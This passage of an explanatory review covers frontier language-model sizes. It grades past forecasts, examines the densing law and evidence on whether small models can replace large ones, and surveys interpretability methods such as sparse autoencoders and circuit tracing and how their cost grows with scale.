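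For other companies, some outsiders estimate model size from the hardware the models probably run on. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, another forum post, suggests that Claude Opus 4 has about 3 trillion parameters because Anthropic probably designed it for Amazon racks with 6 terabytes of memory. GPT-5 probably had to fit on ordinary eight-chip servers, which suggests 300 to 900 billion parameters. The same reasoning gives 10 trillion for Anthropic's Mythos. These guesses are based on the assumption that developers fill the memory they have, so they aren't evidence that more memory made models larger.

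*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) also assumes that the largest model of 2026 has 10 trillion parameters. Nesov thinks this model is probably Mythos 5 and that its training took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Anthropic has not confirmed either number.

### Grading the forecasts

The table quotes or closely paraphrases each forecast. "Unsettled" means that secrecy or time prevents a grade.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Outcome | Confidence in the grade |
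|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, April 2023 | "we're at the end of the era" of "giant, giant models" | Right until about the end of 2024, wrong since | Fairly high |
| Andrej Karpathy, July 2024 | Models must "first get larger before they can get smaller" | The growth has happened; the later fall has not | Fairly high |
| Andrej Karpathy, July 2024 | Models that "think" very well and reliably will be "very very small" | Unsettled: he gave no date | High that it is still open |
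| Erdil, December 2024 | 80% that most next-generation models, probably due in the first half of 2025, will have more parameters than GPT-4 | Unsettled because of secrecy, but more likely right than wrong | Low |
| Erdil, December 2024 | About 60% that frontier sizes will grow less than tenfold in the three years after those models' release | Unsettled until 2028 | High that it is still open |
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | GPT-6 will probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5 | Unsettled because of secrecy | High that it is still open |
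| Josh You, autumn 2025 | No pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027 | Unsettled because of secrecy, and possibly wrong | Low |

Altman made his prediction at an MIT event a month after GPT-4's release. According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, he compared the race for parameters to the old race for faster processor clock speeds, which hit a dead end. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, suspected that cost was a motive, since GPT-4's training had reportedly cost $100 million. Altman's own company released GPT-4o a year later, so he may have been describing its plans as much as predicting an industry trend.

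Altman's full answer was more cautious than the headlines. AIwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) quotes him as saying that OpenAI would let the parameter count fall, or combine several smaller models, if there was a reason to, which commits him to very little. His broader claim about the end of an era failed within two years, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. The grade would change only if the size estimates for both GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 were badly wrong.

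Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla researcher, argued that models are large because developers train them to memorise the internet. Much of a model's size goes to storing obscure facts, which are mixed in with examples of good thinking in the training data. He expected large models to rewrite that data into a better form, each generation preparing text for the next, until even a model the size of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) could seem smart. He conceded in the same post, reproduced on the blog New Savanna (2024), that such a model would sometimes have to look things up.

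The Decoder's *AI models might need to scale down to scale up again* took this to mean that the race for size was about to reverse. But Karpathy expected models to get larger first, and he gave no date, so neither growth nor shrinkage can prove him wrong. Some later evidence supports his distinction. Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed that open-weight models of a given size have become no better at recalling obscure facts since 2023, while their scores on tests of skills such as coding have often improved dramatically.

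Karpathy still held this view in October 2025, when he told interviewer Patel that the "cognitive core" of an intelligent system might need only about a billion parameters. In the same interview, according to Web Directions' *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he warned that model-generated text lacks diversity and that training on it can make models worse. This is a problem for his forecast because the small model is supposed to learn from such text.

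Erdil's 80 percent forecast applies roughly to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Li's central estimates are 3.0 trillion parameters for Gemini and 2.0 trillion for Grok, and the guesses in the forum comment are 3 trillion for Opus and less than 1 trillion for GPT-5. By these figures, three of the four models are larger than GPT-4, which is estimated at 1.8 trillion. But errors of a factor of two are common with these methods, and halving these four figures would put all four models below GPT-4.

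Erdil also forecast, with 60 percent confidence, that the largest models would grow tenfold by 2028. If the largest models of 2025 had about 3 trillion parameters, that would mean 30 trillion. Moonshot's flagship model grew 2.8-fold in a year, and at that pace a tenfold increase takes about 27 months. One company's best year is a weak basis for a trend, but it shows that Erdil's level of confidence was sensible.

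Checking the two compute forecasts requires facts that companies keep secret. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, but it does not publish training compute, so nobody outside the company can check whether the run was larger than GPT-4.5's. If Nesov is right about Mythos 5, then You's forecast was wrong, but by a year or less, and his main point that the next big run had to wait for new data centers would still hold.

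### What forecasters expect now

Nesov expects the largest models to grow from 10 trillion parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028 and 1.4 quadrillion in 2031. He starts from the time it takes to read memory. When a model spans several racks of chips, each token has to pass through them one after another, and every rack must read its share of the parameters. If the parameters fill half the memory and data from users' conversations fills the rest, one pass takes

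T × (R + 1) / 2

Here T is the time a chip needs to read all its memory, and R is the number of racks. Nesov wants up to 80 tokens a second and assumes that drafting several tokens at once triples the speed, which leaves 37.5 milliseconds for each pass. Nvidia's GB200 chips take 24 milliseconds to read their memory, so two racks take 36 milliseconds and three take 48, which is too slow. Two GB200 racks can hold about 27 trillion parameters at half a byte each. The newer Rubin chips take 13 milliseconds to read their memory, so four racks can work one after another and hold 83 trillion parameters.

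These are upper limits, and a company without enough training compute would build something smaller. Nesov argues that the largest models will still be close to what hardware and training budgets allow, because inactive parameters add little to the cost of running a model. Of the 240 trillion parameters in 2028, only 7.9 trillion would be active. He estimates a price of about $165 per million output tokens, compared with the $3,000 that Erdil calculated for a 100-trillion-parameter model on late-2024 hardware. Erdil scaled up GPT-4 with its proportions unchanged, while Nesov assumes a much sparser model and much newer chips.

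Erdil guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer, but the giant model is more competitive at $165 than at $3,000. However, Nesov also calculates that the 2028 model would have less than a quarter of the text it needs, and he does not know how much of the benefit of extra size would remain. His starting figure of 10 trillion parameters is also uncertain. Li's first estimate for GPT-5.5 had a 90 percent range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion, according to Thompson, who compiles estimates of model sizes, and Li's revised range is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

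In *AI+HW 2035*, a ten-year plan for AI and hardware, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) describe growth through size as "approaching saturation" and predict a shift to smaller, specialised models. The researchers, who come from universities and chip companies, expect robots and other machines in the physical world to account for the vast majority of inference by 2035, mostly with small, efficient models. They think models 10 to 100 times smaller could match today's large ones in selected fields.

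Large models would remain "indispensable" for complex reasoning, however, and would also serve as teachers for distillation. Chen and colleagues could therefore be right about most models while Nesov is right about the largest. Their paper is partly a statement of goals, including a thousandfold gain in efficiency. They extrapolated its trends from models released between 2020 and 2025, a period that includes the fall in size but not the growth of 2026. In their data, larger models also tend to be more accurate than smaller ones from the same period. A developer who wants the best model available still has a reason to build a large one, even as the size needed for any fixed level of accuracy falls.

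## Can smaller models replace larger ones?

Small models can now do many jobs that only large ones could do a year or two ago. The model size needed for skills such as mathematics and coding has fallen quickly, but the size needed for recalling facts has hardly changed. Developers have also kept building larger models, so they have used much of the gain in efficiency to make models more capable rather than to reduce computing.

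### How researchers measure capability density

Capability density measures how much ability a model has per parameter. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) calculate it in three steps. They first trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 830 million parameters, on varying amounts of text and fitted a loss formula like the Chinchilla one, but without the constant for the loss that no model can remove. This loss measures how badly a model predicts a worked answer to a test question, rather than ordinary text.

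The second step connects loss to test scores. Most of the reference models are so small that they score no better than guessing, so Xiao and colleagues used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve. The curve is flat near the guessing score at high loss and near the best possible score at low loss.

The third step uses both formulas in reverse, first to convert a model's test score into a loss, then to find the size a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would need to reach that loss. Dividing that size by the model's actual size gives its density. A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

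Xiao and colleagues measured 29 open-weight models on five tests: MMLU, which has exam questions on many subjects, one test of logic, one of mathematics and two of programming. Meta's Llama-1, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The researchers then fitted a line to the highest densities over time:

ln(ρ_max) = A × t + B

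Here ρ_max is the highest density so far and t is the time in days. A is about 0.007, so maximum density doubles about every 99 days (ln 2 / 0.007), or 3.3 months. This is called the densing law. A later version covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B came out four months after Mistral-7B and performed at least as well with 35 percent of the parameters. The team that proposed the law also developed the MiniCPM models and used MiniCPM's training text for its reference models.

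### What the densing law leaves out

Density accounts for parameters but not training compute, so a developer can raise it by training a model for longer. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to more and better training text. By a rough estimate from the loss formula refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 23-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion. The smaller model would have a density of 2.9 without any improvement in method, but training it would take about five times as much compute.

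On this estimate, more text accounts for about a third of the doublings in the rise from below 0.1 to 3. Better data and methods presumably account for most of the rest, along with any inflation of the test scores.

Inflated scores matter most near the top of the S-shaped curve. If the best possible score is 100 percent, going from 90 to 95 percent changes the inferred loss almost four times as much as going from 50 to 55 percent. A few leaked questions can therefore add a lot to a good model's density. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) finds that a single copy of a test in the training data can push the loss below the level that the scaling law predicts for infinite compute. In the density formula, a loss that low would correspond to a reference model of infinite size. The experiments used only small models and a mathematics test, and further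 training on fresh text weakened the effect.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests without any leak. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) finds that scores bunch together more on older benchmarks, and links this to developers' repeated exposure to the same format. Four of the five tests used in the densing paper date from 2020 or 2021. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend newer tests. To limit leaks, they left out models that were fine-tuned after their main training, but many developers mix material like that used in fine-tuning into the main training. Benjamin and Lawrence call the densing paper "very suspect" and offer to explain why in a later post.

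The law also provides little evidence about the largest models. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a model half the size of today's best should match it in about three months. But the densest models in their study had 4 and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best open-weight models at the time, was not among the densest. Nobody has shown that the methods behind a very dense 4-billion-parameter model would let a 200-billion-parameter model match Llama 3.1 405B.

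Shrinking an existing model doesn't reliably raise density either. Xiao and colleagues compared several small models, made by distilling larger models or cutting out parts of them, with the originals. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the model it came from. They suspect that developers hadn't trained the others for long enough.

### Small models for narrow work

For a narrow task, a model can be far smaller than any of these. In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters. She tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other and applies it to a new grid. The model passes a draft answer and intermediate results repeatedly through the same two layers, which partly substitutes for the extra layers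 of a larger network.

The model solved about 45 percent of the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI and 8 percent in the harder second version. It did better than DeepSeek-R1, which has almost 100,000 times as many parameters, but frontier models have since scored far higher on both versions. The comparison was also uneven, because the tiny model had trained only on such puzzles, including the example grids from the test tasks. It cannot answer questions in English. Its scores show that some reasoning takes very few parameters, but not that a small general-purpose model could do the same.

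NVIDIA researchers make a broader case in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak and colleagues, 2025). An agent spends much of its time on routine steps, such as sorting requests or filling in a tool's inputs. The researchers argue that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters can handle most of these steps, especially after fine-tuning on records of the agent's earlier work. A company would call a large model only for the rest. They estimate that small models could replace large ones in 40 to 70 percent of the calls in three open-source agents, but they base this on their own judgement, not a trial.

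Smaller models could save a company a lot of money without fully replacing the large one. If every call to the large model costs the same and the company moves 60 percent of them to a model that costs a twentieth as much, its bill falls by 57 percent, but it still needs the large model for the other 40 percent.

Small differences in reliability also add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 61 percent chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake, compared with 8 percent for a model that is right 95 percent of the time. Software that catches and repairs errors narrows this gap, so small models are best suited to steps that are easy to check.

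It is hard to tell how many companies followed this advice in 2026, because products rarely show which model handled which step. But demand for agents has not made developers abandon large models, and it may even have encouraged the Chinese race to build larger models that NDTV describes.

### Why unrelated facts take up space

Li tested whether the densing law also holds for factual knowledge, using the obscure questions he uses to estimate model sizes. In his data, doubling a model's size adds about 0.045 to its score on a scale from 0 to 1. If density doubled every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size should therefore gain about 0.0129 a month (0.045 / 3.5). Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the actual gain was 0.0013 a month. Over the whole period, that amounts to about 4 percentage points, compared with the roughly 42 the law predicts.

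A gain that small could be due to chance, since the 95 percent range runs from −0.0004 to +0.0033. At the upper end, factual density would double about every 14 months. Li's data therefore rule out the densing law's rate for facts, but not slow progress.

The finding has held up better than Li's estimates of model size. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the analysis on the first version of his data, adjusting for developer and model family and treating negative scores both ways. The monthly change stayed within 0.004 of zero each time. They add that the result does not refute the densing law in general, because Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover factual recall.

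Li also used developers' published scores to see how fast models of a fixed size improved on other tests:

| Test | What it mainly measures | Models | Gain per month at a fixed size (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | Obscure facts | 100 | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA | Facts | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | Knowledge and some reasoning | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder questions of the same kind | 25 | 0.82 |
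| GPQA Diamond | Reasoning about advanced science | 30 | 1.99 |

The more a test depends on reasoning, the faster small models have improved on it. The samples are small, especially for SimpleQA, and developers choose which scores to publish. Still, we would expect this pattern if models can compress skills but not unrelated facts.

A skill can be compressed because one procedure covers many cases. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, but a child can learn a single method for multiplying any of them. No such method gives the founding years of 10,000 schools. Each year takes about 9 bits, so the list takes about 90,000. A shorter code would have to represent some different lists the same way, so it would sometimes give the wrong years. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, the list takes 22,500 to 45,000 parameters, regardless of the model's design.

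Real facts are a little easier to store than this because many follow patterns. A model that has learned when a country began building universities can narrow down the years in which a university there was likely founded. Li chose questions that offer few such clues. He also cites an estimate that memorising everything in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters.

The 9 bits are a minimum, and models may not yet store facts as compactly as possible, so better training could still raise the number of facts per parameter. More efficient reasoning should also leave more room for facts, but Li's results suggest that this has made little difference so far.

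### Looking facts up

A model that can search does not need to memorise the founding year of every school. Li cites research by Mallen and colleagues showing that looking things up works for less popular facts, which a model often fails to recall on its own. The obscure facts that take up so much of a large model are therefore among the easiest to move into a database, and Karpathy's proposed "cognitive core" depends on moving them.

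Having a model look facts up instead of storing them saves a lot of memory but much less computation, because the model has to process the search results. In a rough comparison, a 4-billion-parameter model that reads 2,000 tokens of search results and writes a 150-token answer performs about 1.7 × 10¹³ operations. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, performs about 1.5 × 10¹³ to write the same answer from memory. The small model would probably still be cheaper to run, because it stores only one four-hundredth as many parameters and chips read text more efficiently than they write it.

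The bigger difficulty is knowing what to look up. A question about a school's founding year names the school, but a doctor who describes unusual symptoms may not know the name of the disease. A model with little medical knowledge may search for the wrong thing, or fail to search when it needs to. Searching also works poorly when an answer draws on many loosely connected facts, because the model needs another search for each fact it lacks.

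Extra reasoning does not fill these gaps. Li found that it helped most with moderately obscure facts and not at all with the most obscure ones, so reasoning seems to help a model recall what it has already stored. A small model with a search tool can replace a large one for questions that state clearly what to find. For less clearly defined problems, the small model needs enough background knowledge to search well, and nobody yet knows how many parameters that takes.

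### Catching up in mathematics but not in knowledge

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare the best scores that models of different sizes can reach. They used about 5,000 existing models and evaluated over 2,000 more, with releases from 2022 to 2026. They estimate the score that 98 percent of comparable models stay below, because the single highest score might be a fluke.

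They fitted a formula that predicts this near-best score from a model's size and release date. It uses the score's log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the score to its distance from 100 percent, and lets the effect of size change over time. The first two columns of figures are their results for 13-billion-parameter models. The last column extends their late-period size effect to a model ten times as large, assuming they used natural logarithms.

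| Test | 13 billion parameters, earliest date | 13 billion parameters, latest date | 130 billion parameters, latest date (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% | 99% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% | 76% |

Small models have nearly caught up with larger ones on this mathematics test, but they remain far behind on MMLU-Pro, where broad knowledge matters more. Size still matters in mathematics, and its late effect in log-odds is larger there (0.76) than on MMLU-Pro (0.47). The gap in mathematics scores is small because even the 13-billion-parameter models are close to the maximum, and a harder test could widen it again.

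Zhang and colleagues get different results when they compare models with the same training compute instead of the same size. The best scores for a given amount of compute barely changed on four of the six tests, including MMLU-Pro, as new models appeared up to March 2025. On most tests, those scores were still the limit for models released up to March 2026. The main exception was mathematics, where the improvement came mostly from models trained with a lot of compute.

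This can be reconciled with the rise in 13-billion-parameter models' scores from 3 to 94 percent, because a small model can be trained with a lot of compute. Training 13 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times what GPT-3 took. Li's figures show models of a fixed size improving on MMLU-Pro every month, while Zhang and colleagues find little change at fixed compute. These results would both make sense if developers have been using more training compute per parameter. The two analyses cover different models and test conditions, so this explanation is likely but not proven. If it is right, small models have replaced larger ones partly because their developers used more compute to train them.

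Leaked answers could also explain some of the progress in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by checking whether models released after the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, did better on it than their scores on an older test would predict. Across 90 models, they found a small rise that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15), so modest score inflation remains possible.

### Will cheap models catch up with expensive ones?

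Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the advantage of a large budget will eventually fade. They compare a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leading developer who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both follow the same formula, where C is training compute:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The loss can never fall below 1.7. Each year, better hardware multiplies the compute a dollar buys by 1.4, and better methods have the same effect as multiplying compute by a further 2.8. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 3.9 a year, and the leader's grows by a factor of 14.

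With $1,000 buying 10²⁰ FLOP, the formula gives these results:

| Years | Meek developer's loss above 1.7 | Leader's loss above 1.7 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

The gap grows at first because the leader improves faster. It later shrinks because the leader has almost no loss left to remove while the meek developer keeps improving. According to the formula, the gap peaks after about 3.3 years. Murray's *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems* reports a peak after roughly five years in the researchers' simulation. With the smaller exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found (0.057), the gap peaks after about nine years.

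The leader's spending could not realistically grow at this rate for 20 years, because it would reach about $113 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy. This barely weakens the argument, since a leader that stops increasing its budget is easier to catch. Gundlach and colleagues also tried slower growth and a complete halt after five years, and the gap hardly changed.

Convergence depends much more on how much of the progress in methods reaches small developers. The calculation assumes that the meek developer benefits from every new method as much as the leader does. If the leader kept all its improvements secret and the meek developer gained only from better hardware, the gap would peak at about 0.55 after nearly six years. After 20 years it would still be 0.30, larger than the original peak. Complete secrecy is unlikely, since researchers publish and change jobs, but some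 methods may work only at a large scale.

The other major assumption is that a small gap in loss means a small gap in usefulness. Gundlach and colleagues support it by converting loss into MMLU scores, which also converge. When a task needs several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer. They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5 percent chance of error:

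tokens needed ≈ 2.65 / gap in loss

At the largest gap, 13 tokens are enough to tell the models apart. After 20 years it takes about 220 tokens, which is still only a long paragraph. An ordinary reader would need much more text, but the models would not be strictly identical.

Gundlach and colleagues are unsure about cases where a small difference in loss matters a great deal. For example, only a few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so learning it barely changes the average loss. In a game or other contest, a slightly better player may win nearly every time. Models that learn from their own attempts or from synthetic data do more than imitate a fixed body of human text, so the 1.7 limit may not apply to them. Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from such training.

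The researchers' evidence so far is mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best have been catching up with the best models at any price. When the researchers compared models by size, the gap seemed to be constant or growing, and they call the data inconclusive. For models with 7 billion parameters, the theory predicted that the gap would be largest around 2027, but in the data it was largest in 2023 and 2024.

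Falling prices let users catch up faster than small developers can. A user with a fixed budget can afford a model about nine times as large each year, according to the slowest estimate Gundlach and colleagues cite. But someone still has to train that larger model, so lower prices let more people use large models without replacing the large training runs that produce them. Murray offers DeepSeek-R1, trained for about $6 million, as an early sign of convergence, but it has 671 billion parameters, so it is a large model that was trained cheaply.

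### Where the savings go

Developers can use gains in density to make a model smaller or better, and at the frontier they have more often chosen better, as DeepSeek's flagship models show. V4-Pro, released sixteen months after the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, is 2.4 times as large. If density doubled every 3.5 months, a model with about 28 billion parameters could have matched V3 by the time V4-Pro came out. The densing law may not hold for models this large, but even a much slower gain in density would have allowed DeepSeek to match V3 with a smaller model.

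Prices show the same trend. In December 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, according to Xiao and colleagues. By August 2024, a better model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, cost $0.075, about 1/267 of the price. Prices fell faster than density rose, partly because companies also improved the software that runs the models.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, November 2025) reports a slower but still rapid fall. The price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18. Suppose a benchmark run with the best model costs $100. A year later, the same score would cost $10 to $20, but a run with the new best model would cost $300 to $1,800. The higher cost can come from longer reasoning as well as from larger models, so it does not by itself show that models grew.

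Total computing falls only if use grows more slowly than efficiency. So far, use has grown faster. The four largest American cloud companies have increased their capital expenditure by about 1.7 times a year while the price of a given level of performance kept falling. Cheaper answers make new uses worthwhile, such as agents that call a model hundreds of times for one task. Companies may also be overestimating future demand, so the increase in spending alone does not prove that lower prices caused it.

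Investment may be making small models better too. Measured on MMLU alone, density doubled about every 144 days before ChatGPT's release and about every 95 days afterwards. Xiao and colleagues attribute the change to greater investment and the spread of good open-weight models, though the timing is their only evidence. They want developers to save energy by aiming for density instead of raw performance. But a method that makes a small model denser often improves a large one too, and a company competing to have the best model has good reason to use it on both.

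## Are larger models harder to understand?

Larger models have more parts to explain, but researchers have not found that understanding declines steadily as models grow. The few studies that compare sizes have found mixed results, and even in small language models researchers can trace only part of what happens. Larger models are more expensive to examine. They may also do more of their work without writing it down, which would make them harder to follow by reading their written reasoning.

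### Comparisons across sizes

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports one of the most thorough tests. It covered nine image-recognition networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. The researchers picked about 84 units at random from each network. A unit is a neuron, or a set of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to say which of two new images would activate it more. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

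More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers. With natural images as examples, they were right about 80 percent of the time for all nine networks. None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest, and those trained on 400 million images were no easier than those trained on a million. The 80 percent figure overstates how interpretable the networks are, because each pair contained one of the unit's most activating images and one of its least activating. With less extreme pairs, scores fell sharply.

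Zimmermann and colleagues had reason to expect larger networks to be easier to understand, because a small network has to use one neuron for several unrelated things, while a larger one has room to separate them. They found no sign of improvement with scale, but no large decline either. However, they tested only individual units, and a network with thirteen times as many parameters usually has more units to examine, even if each is equally readable.

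Comparisons of language models are narrower. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) deals with languages whose words a model has to split into many tokens. Its method finds words that the model already pieces together internally and adds them to the vocabulary as single tokens. In tests on four Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, this generally reduced the number of tokens more in the larger models, except in the 4-billion model. The researchers had expected this pattern because larger models have more layers to search and more room for each language. The result concerns one kind of structure, in models far smaller than frontier models.

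*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports measures of readability that improve as training compute grows a thousandfold, but its models were designed to be readable. For ordinary models, the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls it uncertain whether methods developed on small models will work on frontier ones. It also notes that the field has no standard measure of how good an explanation is. Without such a measure, nobody can plot understanding against size, so the alternative is to look at how the methods work and where they fail.

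### Breaking activity into features

Single neurons are a poor place to start because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Suppose a model has only two internal numbers for three concepts:

| Concept in the text | First number | Second number |
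|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Computer code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Law and code have the same first number, so telling them apart takes both numbers. The test for law multiplies each number by law's entry in the table and adds the results. For a text about law, this gives 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1. The tests for French and code both give about −0.5, so setting negative results to zero leaves only law. A French legal text produces the numbers 0.5 and 0.87, and the tests for French and law each give about 0.5, which is weaker but still correct. If all three concepts occur at once, the numbers cancel out and every test gives zero. The trick therefore works only when each text involves just a few of the concepts.

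Real models have thousands of such numbers in each layer, and researchers do not have the table. They train a second network to work it out. One common design, the sparse autoencoder, describes a layer's activity x as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a very long list. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

where x̂ is the activity rebuilt from the features. The first part penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises using many features, with λ setting the balance. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, did this for every layer of five open-weight Gemma 3 models from Google. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

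A list of active features shows what a model is representing, but not how it gets from the prompt to the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trace that path as follows:

1. They train a network of features to stand in for the parts of the model that process each token separately. A feature in one layer can contribute to the output of every later layer, so they call this network a cross-layer transcoder.
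2. They run the model on one prompt and record which features are active. Wherever the stand-in's output differs from the original's, they add the difference back as an unexplained error.
3. They hold the model's attention fixed. Attention is the part that moves information from one token to another. With it fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features. A feature with activity 2 and a connection of strength 0.3, for example, contributes 0.6.
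4. They draw these contributions as a graph and remove the parts with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and 80 percent of the explained behaviour.
5. They strengthen or suppress features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

For example, an 18-layer test model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from the words Digital, Analytics and Group to features that promote each word's first letter, and from those features to others that promote "DAG" as a whole.

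### How much the methods explain

Most behaviour is harder to trace than an acronym. Ameisen and colleagues tested the largest stand-in for the 18-layer model on tokens that the original had predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, which excluded both the easiest tokens and the original's mistakes. The stand-in predicted the same token as the original in only 50 percent of tests. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, Anthropic's researchers gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they had explained only a small part of what the model was doing.

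Holding the attention fixed leaves a large gap in the explanation. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces its answer, "B", to a feature that is active on the correct option. It does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happens in the attention. Anthropic has since published a way to break down attention too. Unexplained errors leave another gap. When a user disguised a request by scrambling its letters, almost every node on those tokens was an error of this kind, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

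A stand-in model that gives the right answer may also reach it in a different way from the original. With their stand-in, Ameisen and colleagues could predict fairly well how changing a feature in the original model would affect layers soon after it, but their predictions were much less accurate for layers far beyond it.

Longer lists of features capture more of a model but divide it into more specific features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features became more specific as the transcoder grew, so people had to group related ones by hand. McDougall and colleagues tested readability by having an AI model write an explanation of each feature, then use the explanation to predict which texts activate that feature. In the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, features from longer lists scored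 about as well as those from shorter ones. Individual features can therefore stay readable while becoming harder to combine into an explanation of the whole model. A larger model probably represents more concepts, so this problem should grow with model size.

People also misread features. With addition problems, researchers can check a feature against every possible case, and Ameisen and colleagues found they had labelled several wrongly. One they took to mean "the sum ends in 5" actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as the many reasons a model may refuse a request.

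### How the cost grows

McDougall and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders for Gemma models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion. In a cross-layer transcoder, each layer's features connect to that layer and all later ones, so the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. The 1-billion-parameter model has 26 layers and therefore 351 connections (26 × 27 / 2). The 27-billion-parameter model has 62 layers and 1,953 connections, 5.6 times as many. Each connection also needs more parameters in the larger model, which passes longer lists of numbers between its layers. Software that skips inactive features can keep the arithmetic roughly proportional to the number of layers, but the memory needed still grows with the square of that number.

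Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters to produce Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for examining five Gemma models. The models have about 44 billion parameters in total, so the tools together are more than 20 times as large. However, many of the tools are alternative versions for the same layer, and a researcher needs only a few of them.

The computing bill is smaller than this suggests. The first Gemma Scope took about 15 percent as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B (Google DeepMind, 2024). At the same share, tools for DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost roughly $2 million to $8 million, based on the estimate of $12 million to $55 million for its main training. The share could well be higher for such a large model. According to the survey, thorough circuit analysis takes many experiments whose cost scales poorly with model size. A company that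 spends billions on computing could still afford this work.

The human attention needed to read these graphs is harder to obtain. Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and it explains only one token, so a 500-token answer would need 500 graphs. More layers and features make this worse, but the problem already exists in an 18-layer model.

### Readable structure in large models

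A different method avoids mapping the whole model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look only for concepts that a Claude model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activity h would affect the activity in the final layer, from which the model chooses its words:

J = average of ∂(final activity) / ∂h

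The average covers a thousand prompts and many positions in each, so J captures what the activity generally leads the model to write rather than its effect in one text. Once researchers have calculated J, they can apply it to the activity on a new prompt to get a ranked list of words, which takes little more than one matrix multiplication.

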